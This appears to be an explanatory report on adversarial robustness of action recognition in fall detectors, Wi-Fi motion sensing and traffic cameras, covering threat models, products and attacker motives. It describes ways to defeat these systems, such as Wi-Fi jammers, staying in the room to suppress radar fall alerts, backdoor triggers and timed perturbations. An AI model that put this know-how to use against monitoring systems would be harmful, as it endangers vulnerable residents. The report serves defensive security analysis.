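# Does adversarial robustness matter for action recognition in smart homes and traffic surveillance?

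## What is action recognition, and what does it mean to attack it?

Action recognition means automatically inferring what a person is doing from sensor data recorded over time. The sensor is often a camera, but it can also be a Wi-Fi receiver or a radar unit. A smart home may use action recognition to detect an older person's fall, and a traffic camera may use it to detect a driver holding a phone. These systems use machine learning models, and researchers have known since 2013 that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input, called adversarial perturbations, can make deep neural networks give wrong answers. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately changes its inputs within stated limits. The model is only one part of a fall alarm or a roadside camera, so the discussion starts with the whole system.

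### From a fall to a response

*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) describes a prototype that has run in one lived-in room since September 2026. (Both authors work for Senecta, the company developing it.) Suppose someone falls beside the bed. A microphone and a thermal camera, which records heat at 160 × 120 pixels, are already running. A gate program that needs little computing power checks for sudden sound and movement that stand out from the room's usual level. When it detects them, it cuts a clip from 3 seconds before the trigger to 15 seconds after. The system sends this clip to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a multimodal large language model (one that takes video and sound as well as text), with an instruction to report a fall only if it is very certain that an upright person collapsed onto the floor. The model returns a verdict and a note of where the person ended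 up. A fixed rule then changes any "fall" that ended on furniture to "no fall", because sitting down heavily is not a fall. If the verdict is still "fall", a loudspeaker plays the question "Are you okay?", and the exchange that follows determines what help comes, if any.

Even without an attack, the system can miss a fall at any of these stages. The gate does not trigger on a slow, quiet collapse in a room that is already busy. On a public set of staged laboratory falls, the model detected 69% of the falls by people held out of prompt development. In the home, it detected 4 of the 9 staged falls visible to the camera and raised no false alarms on 395 clips of ordinary life. Many of the misses were due to a cautious sentence in the instruction about people who drop out of view. Without that sentence, the model detected all 9 falls but also began to label deliberate lie-downs as falls.

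Other systems score the sensor stream continuously instead of waiting for a trigger. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, describe the usual arrangement for video. A window slides along the stream, and at each position the model outputs a score for every action it was trained to recognize. C3D, the model they worked with, takes 16 consecutive frames, about half a second at 30 frames per second. The successive scores form a curve for each action, which the system smooths before identifying the action.

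Something still has to turn scores into an alert. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, spell out one such rule, using recordings of real falls from motion sensors worn on the lower back. Their detector moves forward one second at a time and gives each instant the highest score of any window covering it. Wherever that score passes a threshold it opens an episode, and it merges episodes less than a minute apart so that a burst of detections raises one alarm. The threshold is a policy choice as much as a technical one. At the default setting their best method caught 75% of falls at 0.35 false alarms per hour. With a much lower threshold it caught 94%, at 3.41 per hour. (Each recording was a 20-minute stretch around a fall, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary days.)

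### Video, skeletons, Wi-Fi and radar

Four kinds of input matter for action recognition in homes and on roads. The most familiar is video, which is a sequence of frames, each a grid of colour values. Video captures a lot of detail, including faces, clothing and furniture, and a model may come to rely on any of it.

A skeleton is a simplified version of the same scene. One model finds the head, shoulders, elbows, knees and other joints in each frame and records them as points, linked like bones. A second model classifies how the points move. The system in *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (2026) sends the points over the network instead of the raw video, which saves bandwidth and gives the resident some privacy. An attacker can then tamper with either the images that go into the first model or the points that come out.

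Wi-Fi sensing uses channel state information, a receiver's measurement of how the surroundings change the signal. In each of the many narrow frequency bands of a Wi-Fi transmission, the received signal is roughly the transmitted signal multiplied by a channel term, plus noise. A receiver that knows what was transmitted can therefore estimate the channel term by dividing the received signal by the transmitted one. A moving body changes the reflections in the room and therefore the channel. Guarino, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *XAI2CSI*, cut these measurements into windows of 333 milliseconds, each overlapping the next by half, and fed them to a neural network.

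Radar sends out its own signal, which in *Beyond Gait* (2026) is a series of chirps whose frequency rises steadily. The difference in frequency between a chirp and its echo gives the distance, the change in the echo from one chirp to the next gives the speed towards or away from the unit, and small timing differences between antennas give the angle. The system's software removes echoes from things that do not move, such as furniture, so a person who becomes completely still is removed too. A fall detector built on the same processing would have to detect the fall while it is happening, because a person lying still afterwards may not appear in the data.

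These categories overlap. For example, *WiFi based Human Fall and Activity Recognition using Transformer based Encoder Decoder* (2025) uses one model to convert channel state information into skeletons and a second to classify them, with 90.5% accuracy on falls.

### What counts as an attack

The standard way to write down an adversarial perturbation is as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

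Here x is the original clip, which for C3D is 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each, or 602,112 numbers. The perturbation δ has the same number of values, each added to the corresponding value in x. The model is f, and y is the correct label, such as "falling". L is the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce and the attacker tries to increase. The double bars denote the size of δ, and the subscript p specifies how it is measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single value, so ε might allow each colour value to move by a few steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Another is the overall magnitude across the whole clip, which permits a big change to a few frames and none to the rest.

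Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, express the same idea as a condition that the output must differ from the correct label while the size of the perturbation stays under a limit. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "sitting", which makes it harder. For skeletons, δ moves joints, and for Wi-Fi it alters channel measurements. The formula still applies, but a sensible limit on changes to colour values has no obvious equivalent for joint positions.

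A perturbation δ chosen by an attacker can do far more harm than random noise of the same size. As a rough approximation, the change to each of the 602,112 numbers raises or lowers the loss a little. Random noise raises it in some places and lowers it in others, so most of the effects cancel. If every number had equal influence, the typical net effect would grow only with the square root of their count. An attacker can choose every change to raise the loss, so the effects add up in full. Under these assumptions, the chosen perturbation is about 776 times as strong as the noise. Real models are not linear and their inputs do not have equal influence, so the figure should not be taken literally. It does show how a change too faint for a person to notice can alter the output of a model that visible random noise barely affects.

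Dim light, blur, lost network packets and unfamiliar rooms also cause errors, sometimes very large ones, without anyone choosing them. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), the best of five video models fell from 79.2% accuracy on clean clips to 62.9% under the strongest level of common image corruptions. Guarino and colleagues' Wi-Fi models fell further, from 88–98% when training covered every setting to no more than 28% in an office left out of training. Blind guessing among the five activities would have scored about 20%. Radar fall detectors have a related weakness because developers mostly train and test them on scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, as *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) points out, and those scripts contain few slow collapses or faints.

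A missed fall is equally serious for the person on the floor whether the cause was an unfamiliar office or an attack, but the cause matters when deciding what to fix. More varied training data may help the model in an unfamiliar office but do little against an attacker who searches for its remaining errors. The distinction also affects how to interpret an attack result. If random noise of the same size does nearly as much damage as the attack, the model is fragile and the attacker's method added little.

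### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can access and what limits them. The most useful common vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy does not cover ordinary inaccuracy.

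Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. Integrity attacks make the system give the output the attacker wants, availability attacks stop other people from getting reliable service from it, and privacy attacks make it leak information. An integrity attack on an alarm causes either a missed event or a false alarm. Enough false alarms become an availability attack, because people turn off a device that keeps interrupting them.

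**Knowledge.** In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. An attacker without inside knowledge can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can easily send that many to a cloud service, but would have great difficulty doing so with an alarm whose only response is to phone a relative.

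**Access.** The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities: control over the training data, the training labels, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code, and the ability to submit queries. When the inputs come from a sensor, an attacker can control them in two ways. They can break into the network or device and alter the data after the sensor has recorded them, or they can act in the scene or over the air so that the sensor itself records the perturbation. The second is a physical attack. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, faint perturbations tend to be lost under real lighting, distance and movement, so physical attackers mostly use clearly visible patterns.

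An evasion attack happens at deployment, when the attacker alters the input to a finished model. A poisoning attack happens during training, when the attacker inserts or modifies training examples or tampers with the model itself. Poisoning may make the model less accurate overall or cause errors only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden response to a trigger. For example, a fall detector with a backdoor might work properly for years but report "sitting" whenever a certain patterned cushion is in view. For a backdoor of this kind, the attacker usually needs access twice, once to plant the response and once to present the trigger.

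An attacker targeting live video does not know in advance what the person will do or where the system will cut one clip from the next. A universal perturbation, a single fixed δ that works on many inputs, including unseen ones, removes the need to predict the action. Li and colleagues found that a perturbation prepared for one alignment with the clip can fail when the clip starts a few frames later, so they had to design their universal perturbation to work wherever the clip starts.

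**Concealment.** The limit ε is usually a proxy for invisibility to a human viewer. That makes sense if a guard is watching the footage, but much less if nobody is. An attacker may also need to hide from people who see only the system's output. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who wanted one kind of action misclassified and all others classified correctly, because many obviously wrong labels would reveal the attack.

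Their full threat model assumes an attacker who knows the network, has its training data, and can insert changes into the live stream, either by intercepting it or through malware installed beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box assumptions mainly as a way to test a model against the worst case, which is a fair reason to make them but not evidence that such an attacker exists.

Real evasion can also be much cruder than the formula. Vassilev and colleagues cite a man who, according to US prosecutors, wore wigs to get past a face-recognition check. In another case, attackers got images past a commercial phishing detector by cropping, masking and blurring them, without any optimisation.

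### From clips to events

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, normally the share of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack but gets wrong after it. For video and Wi-Fi, each input is a clip or window, but residents care about the whole event, and one fall may span several clips.

Suppose a fall spans five clips, the model would have recognised all five, and an attack fools each with a probability of 80%. If any one recognised clip can raise the alarm, the attack must fool all five. When errors are independent this happens in 0.8⁵ of cases, or 33%. When they are fully correlated, so that an attack which fools one clip fools them all, it happens in 80%. A designer who wants fewer false alarms may require several clips to agree, and that changes the result again:

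| Recognised clips needed for an alert | Falls missed, independent errors | Falls missed, fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 33% | 80% |
| 2 of 5 | 74% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 80% |

A sensible precaution against false alarms can therefore give the attacker a higher chance of success than the rate per clip suggests. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm has better odds under the any-clip rule, since five independent tries at 80% each have a 99.97% chance of producing at least one success.

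Real systems probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Neighbouring clips show the same person in the same room and often share data. With ten-second windows and one-second steps, each window shares nine seconds with the next. A universal perturbation applied throughout also alters every clip in the same way. Aderinola and colleagues measured error clustering in their unattacked wearable data and found between 1.09 and 6.07 false detections per false alarm, depending on the method. Most of the clustering came from windows of 30 or 60 seconds, however, and at the window lengths that performed best the range was only 1.00 to 1.78. These figures are a reason not to assume independence, but they describe ordinary false alarms, not attacked falls, so they cannot be used to estimate clustering under attack. Misaligned clip boundaries and a moving body may reduce clustering by spoiling the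 perturbation for some clips but not others. An experimenter therefore has to count missed events directly.

In the prototype that Junca and Junca tested, the gap can disappear. If a fall trips the gate only once, it produces one clip, which the model reviews once, so an attack that fools the model on that clip hides the fall.

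## What do homes and road authorities actually use?

Most of the sensing systems that households and road authorities use in 2026 detect that something moved, that somebody is present, or that the thing in view is a person and not a dog. They do not recognise actions, which would require their output to change if the same person did something different in the same place. A motion sensor gives the same alert for a child dancing and a burglar going through the drawers. A fall detector does need to recognise actions, because it has to tell a collapse from someone kneeling to look under the bed. Marketing often blurs this difference, but an attack on action recognition can only do damage where a product relies on it.

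### Motion sensing over Wi-Fi

The biggest recent launch involves motion detection. Comcast (2026), a large US internet provider, announced Xfinity Shield in August 2026 and described it as protection for tens of millions of homes and devices. Its free tier includes WiFi Motion, which detects changes in the radio signal between the home router and other connected devices and notifies the customer by phone. It doesn't take pictures or identify people. Customers have to switch it on, so the number of homes using it could be far below Comcast's figure.

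According to Comcast's support page, written for an earlier release of the feature, the customer chooses up to three stationary devices, and each forms an oval sensing area with the router. Movement inside an oval disturbs the signal and triggers a notification that names the device but doesn't give an exact location or describe what happened. By default, even a small pet can set it off. Continuous movement produces a single notification, and after the movement stops, the app waits two minutes before it will send another. The feature infers much less than the research models in Guarino and colleagues' study, which sorted Wi-Fi measurements into five activities.

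The same page states that WiFi Motion is not a home security service, that nobody monitors it professionally, and that Comcast does not guarantee its performance. But TechSpot reports that a Comcast executive said at the August launch that customers could use it for "a basic level of security". If customers believe him, a burglar would benefit from being able to move around without triggering it. The system may also miss people who are not trying to evade it. The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* relays a report that the option to ignore small pets may also cause it to miss small children.

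Comcast's $15-a-month plan adds a camera that uses object recognition to tell people, pets, vehicles and packages apart. The plan also lets customers call for emergency help by tapping a button, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because the customer makes that call, a mistaken sensor reading does not trigger it.

Liu (2025), in *Operators could maximise the capabilities of existing in-home equipment*, reports that a growing number of vendors and telecoms operators have deployed Wi-Fi motion sensing since 2019. Verizon launched its version, Home Awareness, in 2022, but a notice in its *Home Awareness Terms and Conditions* said the service would shut down on 15 April 2026. Home Awareness had offered to distinguish people from pets. Verizon warned customers in the terms not to treat it as an emergency notification system and said the service would not send the authorities to their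 home.

The IEEE, which develops the Wi-Fi standards, published the 802.11bf amendment in September 2025. IEEE defines its subject as using Wi-Fi equipment to obtain measurements that may help estimate features of objects in an area. *An Overview on IEEE 802.11bf* (Du, Hua and colleagues, 2023) describes obtaining those measurements as the most essential problem for the standard. Most chip makers had not given outsiders access to channel state information, so researchers depended on a few older network cards that exposed it. The amendment gives devices a common way to announce that they can sense, arrange a measurement and report the result. Each product still needs its own software to classify that result, for example as a fall or a cat, so the new standard is not evidence that Wi-Fi activity recognition is already in use.

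Du and colleagues list activity recognition, falls and gestures among the intended uses, with frequencies below 7 GHz for whole-body movement and 60 GHz for hands and fingers. They also explain why it is hard to infer what people are doing from the signals. Each receiver registers only the part of a movement directed towards or away from it, so the same activity can look different in another part of the room. Most prototypes relied on a clear pause between activities, but people do not always pause. Someone sitting still produces measurements much like those of an empty room.

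Industry plans go further than current products. CableLabs' *How Wireless Networks Are Learning to Sense the World Around Them* (2026), from the cable industry's research organisation, says that home routers make fall detection for elderly residents possible, but names no product that does it. CableLabs expects the next generation of Wi-Fi to bring many more sensing products. Comcast has also suggested that its technology could eventually help people live at home for longer as they age. A software update could then turn a motion sensor into a fall detector, and the research on attacking Wi-Fi activity recognition would apply to very many homes. As of autumn 2026, this possibility is a reason to test such products before release, but it is not evidence of a present risk.

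### Fall detectors

Fall detection is the clearest case of action recognition in daily use. SafelyYou, a US company, sells a camera system to facilities that care for people with dementia. SafelyYou's *FAQ* (2021) describes a camera near the bedroom ceiling that sends video to a computer on the premises. The computer deletes video in which it detects no falls and uploads the rest for authorised staff to view. Staff receive a notification by phone or through the nurse call system, and a person reviews each detected fall as quickly as possible to confirm it.

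SafelyYou's documents seem to differ on whether that review comes before or after the alert. In an undated study protocol, a human reviewer notifies the facility after the system detects something. On its current product page, the company promises to alert staff within seconds, which leaves a reviewer very little time, and it mentions expert review mainly as a way to learn from falls afterwards. The order matters because a reviewer who comes first can stop a false alarm before staff respond to it.

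In this design, reviewers see only the clips that the model flags, so they cannot catch a fall that the model misses, including one hidden by an attacker. Deleting the unflagged video protects residents' privacy, but it also removes footage that could have exposed the attack. SafelyYou does not guarantee its accuracy and tells facilities to follow their existing procedures when the system misses a fall.

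Nobi, a Belgian company, builds a camera and a fall detector into a ceiling lamp. *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* (Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues) studied 800 of these lamps in English care homes. At first the lamps recorded falls without alerting staff, who took 11 minutes on average to reach a resident who had fallen. After the homes switched the alerts on, the average dropped to 2.99 minutes.

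The learning mode resembles a successful attack because the lamps were in place but staff received no alerts. On that comparison, suppressing an alert would leave a resident on the floor about eight minutes longer. The true difference could be greater, because staff in the learning period knew they would get no alerts, whereas staff who rely on the lamps may check on residents less often. An average can also obscure much longer delays, such as when nobody finds a resident until morning. The lamps supplied the record of falls, so both figures may omit falls they failed to detect.

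How staff and the device handle an alert can matter as much as the detection. According to Lancaster University's *Functionalities of the Nobi device*, an appendix to the evaluation, staff confirm an alert by pressing a key on the phone. The lamp can then close the alert automatically if it detects nobody sitting or lying on the floor for five minutes, so an error in the same sensing system could end a genuine alarm. When staff close a fall alert in the app, fall detection in that room pauses for 15 minutes by default so that carers helping the resident do not set it off again. After a false alarm, accidental or deliberate, this pause could leave a real fall undetected. The appendix also notes that staff can close alerts remotely without checking on the resident. Nobi planned to let homes require someone to be in the room, with a target date of early 2026.

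In private homes, the lamp asks the resident whether everything is all right and, if necessary, calls a relative or another trusted contact. Medguard's *Nobi Smart Lamp*, a reseller's product page, adds that it can open the front door when required. The Care Home Environment's *Innovative light set to transform falls prevention and detection* describes a further step in which the lamp notifies the emergency services. Door release makes sense for letting a paramedic in, but it is also the most worrying output of any home product discussed here. If the lamp opens the door without waiting for a person to decide, anyone who can fake a fall may be able to get into the house. Neither description makes clear whether a person has to approve the door release, so a buyer should ask.

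Radar fall detectors don't use cameras. Alcove's leaflet *The Cassius Radar Sensor* (2022) describes a wall-mounted unit that detects when a person goes from standing or sitting to the floor. The unit beeps for 60 seconds and then texts a responder the resident has chosen. A similar sensor made by Vayyar works with alert software from AVERio. According to AVERio's *Basic Principle of Fall Detection* (2022), the software raises an alert if the person stays down for about 50 seconds and cancels the process if they get up before then.

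Neither product raises an alert when it detects a second person in the room, because the designers assume that the second person will help. That assumption fails if the second person caused the fall. An abusive relative or carer could suppress the alert by staying in the room, without knowing anything about machine learning or making the model mistake the fall for something else. Alcove warns that a pet can also suppress the alert if it is mistaken for a visitor. Both documents date from 2022, and later software may behave differently.

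### Cameras that describe events, and gesture control

Some home cameras now describe each recording in a sentence. Amazon's Ring introduced these descriptions in 2025, and Google did the same for its Nest cameras using Gemini. A description such as "a person is carrying a box down the steps" names an action, so generating it counts as action recognition, even though the action doesn't come from a fixed list. The models run on the companies' servers. The description appears in a notification or a searchable history, and the householder may or may not check it against the video.

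A wrong description does little by itself, but it could help a burglar if the householder reads "a person delivers a parcel" and puts the phone away. Google's *Nest Additional Terms of Service* (2025) cover the devices in general and do not single out written descriptions. They warn of false alarms and missed detections when a device is badly installed or something blocks its sensors. They also state that Google will never send emergency services to a customer's home and that Nest devices are not certified for emergency dispatch unless expressly approved for use with a professional monitoring company.

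Gesture control is a real use of action recognition in homes. Google's Nest Hub Max, a smart display released in 2019, let users pause music by raising a hand to its camera. No person checks such a command, but the worst likely result of an error is that the music stops. The consequences would be more serious if a household let a gesture unlock a door.

The table sets out the home products. "Not stated" means that the documents named above do not settle the point.

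| Product or use | What it infers | Where the model runs | What an alert triggers | Human check | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comcast WiFi Motion | Movement near chosen devices | Not stated; the router does the sensing | Phone notification | Customer, afterwards | Not a home security service |
| Verizon Home Awareness, due to close April 2026 | Movement; person or pet | Not stated | Activity report in the app | Customer, afterwards | Not an emergency notification system |
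| SafelyYou | Falls on video | Computer on the premises | Message to care staff | Reviewer, but only for detected falls | Accuracy not guaranteed |
| Nobi lamp | Falls, getting in and out of bed | Not stated; the lamp has its own processor | Call or message to staff or family; possibly door release | Resident's reply, then staff or family | Not yet meant for large shared rooms |
| Alcove Cassius radar | Moving from standing or sitting to the floor | Not stated | Text message after 60 seconds | Responder, afterwards | No alarm if several people are present |
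| Vayyar radar with AVERio | A fall, then staying down | Not stated | Alert after about 50 seconds | Not stated | No alert if a second person enters |
| Google Nest cameras | People and events, described in words | Company servers for the descriptions | Phone notification | Customer, afterwards | Most devices not certified for emergency dispatch |
| Gesture control | A few set hand movements | Usually the device | A command, such as pausing music | None | Varies by device |

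### What road authorities use

Automated systems on roads mostly monitor vehicles. Automatic incident detection uses cameras, radar or wire loops under the road surface to detect stopped cars, queues, wrong-way driving and sometimes people on foot. National Highways, which runs England's motorways, uses radar to find stopped vehicles on stretches without a permanent hard shoulder. The alert goes to a control room, where an operator can check a camera, close a lane and send help. A separate system detects queuing traffic and automatically lowers the speed limit on overhead signs. Neither system requires action recognition, and a pedestrian on a motorway is an emergency whatever they are doing.

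Cameras that detect phone use come closer to action recognition. The Australian state of New South Wales has used them to fine drivers since 2020 and added missing seat belts in 2024. A roadside camera photographs the front seats through the windscreen, software picks out the images that may show an offence, and trained staff check those images before anyone issues a fine. (Driver-monitoring cameras inside vehicles are a separate technology, which carmakers and fleet operators install.)

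The software checks still photographs for a phone in a hand or a fastened seatbelt, so it does not need to track movement. Attacks that disrupt how video models process motion therefore have limited relevance, and attacks on image classifiers and object detectors are a better guide. The human check protects innocent drivers from false matches, but it cannot catch a driver who fools the software, because staff do not review the images that the software rejects.

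At pedestrian crossings, detection can change the signals directly. Britain's Puffin crossings have used sensors for decades to keep traffic waiting while someone is still on the road, and to cancel a request when the person who pressed the button walks away. These sensors respond to presence and position. A few newer systems attempt more, such as the cameras Graz University of Technology developed for Vienna, which judge from a pedestrian's movements whether they want to cross and, if so, request a green light. This is close to action recognition, though the system doesn't need to identify what the person is doing.

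Near-miss analysis also uses road users' paths. Software tracks road users in video and calculates how close they came to colliding. One common measure is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a cyclist clears the spot at 10.0 seconds and a car arrives at 11.2, the gap is 1.2 seconds. Engineers use many of these measurements to find dangerous junctions, usually long after the events.

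Road equipment has no real equivalent of the consumer terms that Comcast or Google publish. Performance limits usually appear in an authority's contract with its supplier and vary by contract, so the table below describes typical designs and omits the column for those limits.

| Use | What it infers | Where the model runs | What an output triggers | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident detection | Stopped vehicles, queues, people on the road | Roadside unit or control centre | Control-room alert; sometimes automatic signs | Usually an operator, but not before automatic signs |
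| Phone and seat-belt cameras | A held phone or missing belt in a photograph | Roadside unit or supplier's servers | Possible fine | Yes, for flagged images only |
| Pedestrian detection at crossings | Presence, position, sometimes intention to cross | At the crossing | Longer, requested or cancelled crossing time | None |
| Near-miss analysis | Paths and the gaps between them | Roadside unit or remote server | A safety report | Engineers, later |

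### Which outputs could an attacker turn into harm?

An attacker gains most from a system whose output decides something important and which nobody independently checks in time. Fall detectors are the clearest example. A suppressed alert leaves someone on the floor, and a private home may have no carer making regular rounds. False alarms are usually less dangerous, because a resident can respond to the lamp or a carer can look into the room. The exceptions are alarms that open a door, pause further detection or come so often that people stop responding.

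Many more people have a reason to fool phone-detection cameras, since every driver who uses a phone at the wheel would benefit. If enough of them succeed, other road users are harmed. Trying to incriminate somebody else is much less promising, because the attacker would have to fool the human reviewer as well as the software.

Failures at pedestrian crossings can also cause physical harm. If a detector loses track of a slow walker, the lights may change before the person reaches the other side. But this is a failure to detect a person, and it need not involve a model that classifies actions. The same is true when a Wi-Fi motion sensor misses a burglar or a stopped car never shows up in the control room. These systems all deserve protection, but a high attack success rate against a video model trained to tell running from jumping is weak evidence about how vulnerable they are.

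Written descriptions of camera footage are harder to classify. Today they mostly inform a householder who can check the video. If a company used them to decide whether to call for help or which recordings to keep, the same mistake could do as much damage as a missed fall.

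## Who would attack a home monitoring system, and what could they reach?

Burglars have jammed home cameras, criminals have guessed camera passwords, and a woman in San Diego watched her ex-husband's family through the family's own cameras. None of these documented cases involved an adversarial perturbation against activity recognition, but they show who has a reason to interfere with home monitoring and how much access such people tend to have. Because motives and access vary so much, home systems need five threat models: an intruder outside the home, a person with legitimate access, someone who benefits if the system misses a fall, a remote criminal and a compromised supplier.

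### An intruder outside

A burglar wants to suppress an alert for as long as the burglary lasts. They choose the time, ideally when the house is empty, and it does them little harm if the householder finds out the next day that the camera stopped working. They need to know whether the camera depends on Wi-Fi, but nothing about the model. A jammer can drown out a Wi-Fi camera's signal with radio noise, blocking both video and alerts.

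The best-documented case is from Massachusetts, where three men pleaded guilty in August 2025 (MySouthborough, *Plea Deal reached for “Large Scale Burglary Ring” that included Southborough home*, 2025). They had broken into homes 43 times across 25 communities between 2018 and 2024 and taken property worth more than $4 million. The district attorney said they used Wi-Fi jammers, according to Franklin Observer's *Crime Did Pay. Trio That Stole $4 Mil from Homes, Sentenced*. Fortune's *Police bust ‘very sophisticated’ burglary ring that used Wi-Fi jammers* (2024), an Associated Press report on the indictments, adds that they researched their targets to strike when families were out, avoided alarms and minimized their phone use. Neither the Franklin Observer nor the Fortune article gives the number of break-ins in which they used a jammer.

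In May 2026, police in Southern California arrested seven burglary suspects, three of whom had a jammer with them, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *High-tech burglary rings target SoCal homes*. Officials said such crews also hid cameras in boxes covered with artificial turf to learn residents' routines, or left a food-delivery bag on the porch and rang the bell to check whether anyone was home. Police caught another of the seven after a homeowner spotted an intruder on a security camera, so burglars have reason to fear a working camera.

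Jamming is also used in lesser crimes. Police near Pittsburgh believe that thieves who break into cars carry cheap jammers to disable doorbell cameras, according to CBS News' *Vehicle break-ins across Pittsburgh area linked as suspects jam doorbell cameras*. *Homeland Security warns of rise in Chinese tech firms' smuggling* (Xavier, 2025) cites a US government figure that customs seizures of signal jammers have risen by roughly 830% since 2021. That figure covers all types of jammers, and some of the rise may come from more thorough searches. It doesn't show what share of burglaries involve jamming.

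A jammer doesn't interrupt a camera connected by cable, and a camera with a memory card can keep recording. Wi-Fi motion sensing is more vulnerable because it uses the radio signal both to detect motion and to send the alert. A product could treat a sudden loss of signal as suspicious, but home Wi-Fi also drops out for harmless reasons, and each of those dropouts would cause a false alarm.

Action recognition hardly matters to a burglar if the camera reports any person in the garden, because making "climbing through a window" look like "walking" wouldn't prevent the alert. The Nobi lamp's door release would be a more valuable target, but the lamp hangs indoors, so a burglar on the doorstep can't stage a fall in front of it. They would need an accomplice inside, or access to the account or the data.

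### A person with legitimate access

An abusive partner or a neglectful carer is harder to keep out because the system has to give them access. Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar (2026), in *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things*, adopt the term "UI-bound adversaries" for people who do harm through a device's ordinary user interface, without hacking. The abuser may own the account, or have persuaded or threatened the victim into sharing a password. A disabled person's possible abusers include partners, carers, guardians and extended family.

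In the San Diego case, the ex-husband alleged that his former wife had linked his Ring account to half a dozen Amazon Alexa devices registered to her, according to Law & Crime's *Woman secretly livestreamed more than 700 hours of her ex-husband*. He put her viewing at 44,640 minutes over two months, which is exactly 12 hours a day for 62 days, so it looks more like an estimate than a total from the camera's logs. Los Angeles Times' *San Diego woman accused of spying on ex-husband’s family gets probation* (2026) reports that she pleaded guilty to misdemeanour electronic eavesdropping in June 2026. The family had noticed the camera's blue recording light coming on when none of them had started a recording, and later heard her voice from the camera.

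An abuser or carer who wants to suppress a fall alert can often do so very easily. If the alert goes to the abuser's own phone, they can ignore it. A carer may be able to close it remotely, but if the software records who closed it and when, a carer hiding neglect has some reason to prefer a method that looks like an ordinary missed fall. With the Alcove and AVERio radar systems, staying in the room is enough to suppress the alert. Researchers have demonstrated subtler methods, including an attack on fall detection that uses a metasurface (an engineered surface that changes how radio waves reflect), but few carers would have the skill or the need to use them.

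False alarms can also help an abuser. Straw and colleagues argue that tampering with the data from a medical device can support what they call "medical gaslighting". With a fall detector, an abuser might set off repeated false alarms until relatives and staff stop believing the resident.

There are no good figures for how often partners misuse home devices. Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse charity, recorded 967 referrals to its team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 542 the year before. That total includes many things unrelated to smart homes. In 414 cases, for example, the survivor reported economic abuse, such as a partner taking out car finance in her name. Kiera Brodie, who leads training for the same team, lists manipulated lightbulbs, hidden cameras and covert use of smart assistants. She says in *Lessons from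 the Frontline* that reports of hidden surveillance and misuse of connected devices continue to grow, but gives no separate count.

Fall detectors are largely missing from this research. *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence* describes how researchers in Australia tested 13 popular devices in early 2020 to see how a partner could abuse them. The devices included three brands of security camera and two of smart doorbell, but no fall detector. Straw and colleagues list falls alarms among the devices that studies of technology-facilitated abuse have left out. In their simulated investigation, forensic practitioners routinely overlooked medical devices. The scenario involved an insulin pump and hearing aids, so it is only indirect evidence of how investigators would treat a fall detector. A fall detector that looks like a lamp or a small box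 on the wall might be even easier to overlook.

### Someone who gains from a missed fall

Either side in a lawsuit could benefit financially if a monitoring system misses a fall. A care home that expects a negligence claim is better off if no record shows that a resident fell at two in the morning and lay on the floor until breakfast. A claimant suing the home or the manufacturer benefits if it is clear that the resident fell and that the alarm did not go off. This threat model is based on who stands to gain, not on a recorded incident.

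This attacker has the best reason of the five to want an adversarial perturbation. Unplugging the detector leaves a gap in its log, which an insurer or a court would notice. With a perturbation, the log could be wrong but still show that the device was switched on and working normally. An attacker planning a claim can also choose when the fall happens, which removes one of the harder parts of attacking live video.

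A claimant could get the same result without any attack, however, because these systems already miss falls. The Junca and Junca prototype caught only 4 of 9 falls in the home. At that rate, if the detector's errors were independent, a person who staged two falls would have about an 80% chance of at least one miss. Nine falls is a tiny sample, though, and the claimant would have to explain the alarm raised by each fall the system did detect. Lowering oneself slowly to the floor might work better, since slow collapses are a known weakness of these systems.

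The care home, by contrast, can't know when a resident will fall, so it would have to run a perturbation all the time, in every room where a fall might lead to a claim. Leaving the fall out of the incident report afterwards is much easier. If a system like SafelyYou's deletes video in which it detects no fall, a missed fall also leaves less evidence to contradict the report.

### A remote criminal with a camera or an account

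Strangers mostly get in with weak or reused passwords. In a complaint announced in May 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission said attackers had compromised the accounts of about 55,000 US customers of Ring, Amazon's camera company, by trying passwords stolen from other services or guessing them automatically. Some attackers used the cameras' speakers to shout racist abuse at children, and some threatened a family with physical harm unless it paid a ransom. They also changed important device settings.

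The worst intrusions affected a small share of the compromised accounts. 6abc's *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video* quotes the complaint as alleging further invasive acts in at least 910 accounts, covering about 1,250 devices. That is about 1.7% of the compromised accounts, though the true share could be higher. The attacks continued through December 2019. Ring settled, and the FTC sent 117,044 refund payments to customers.

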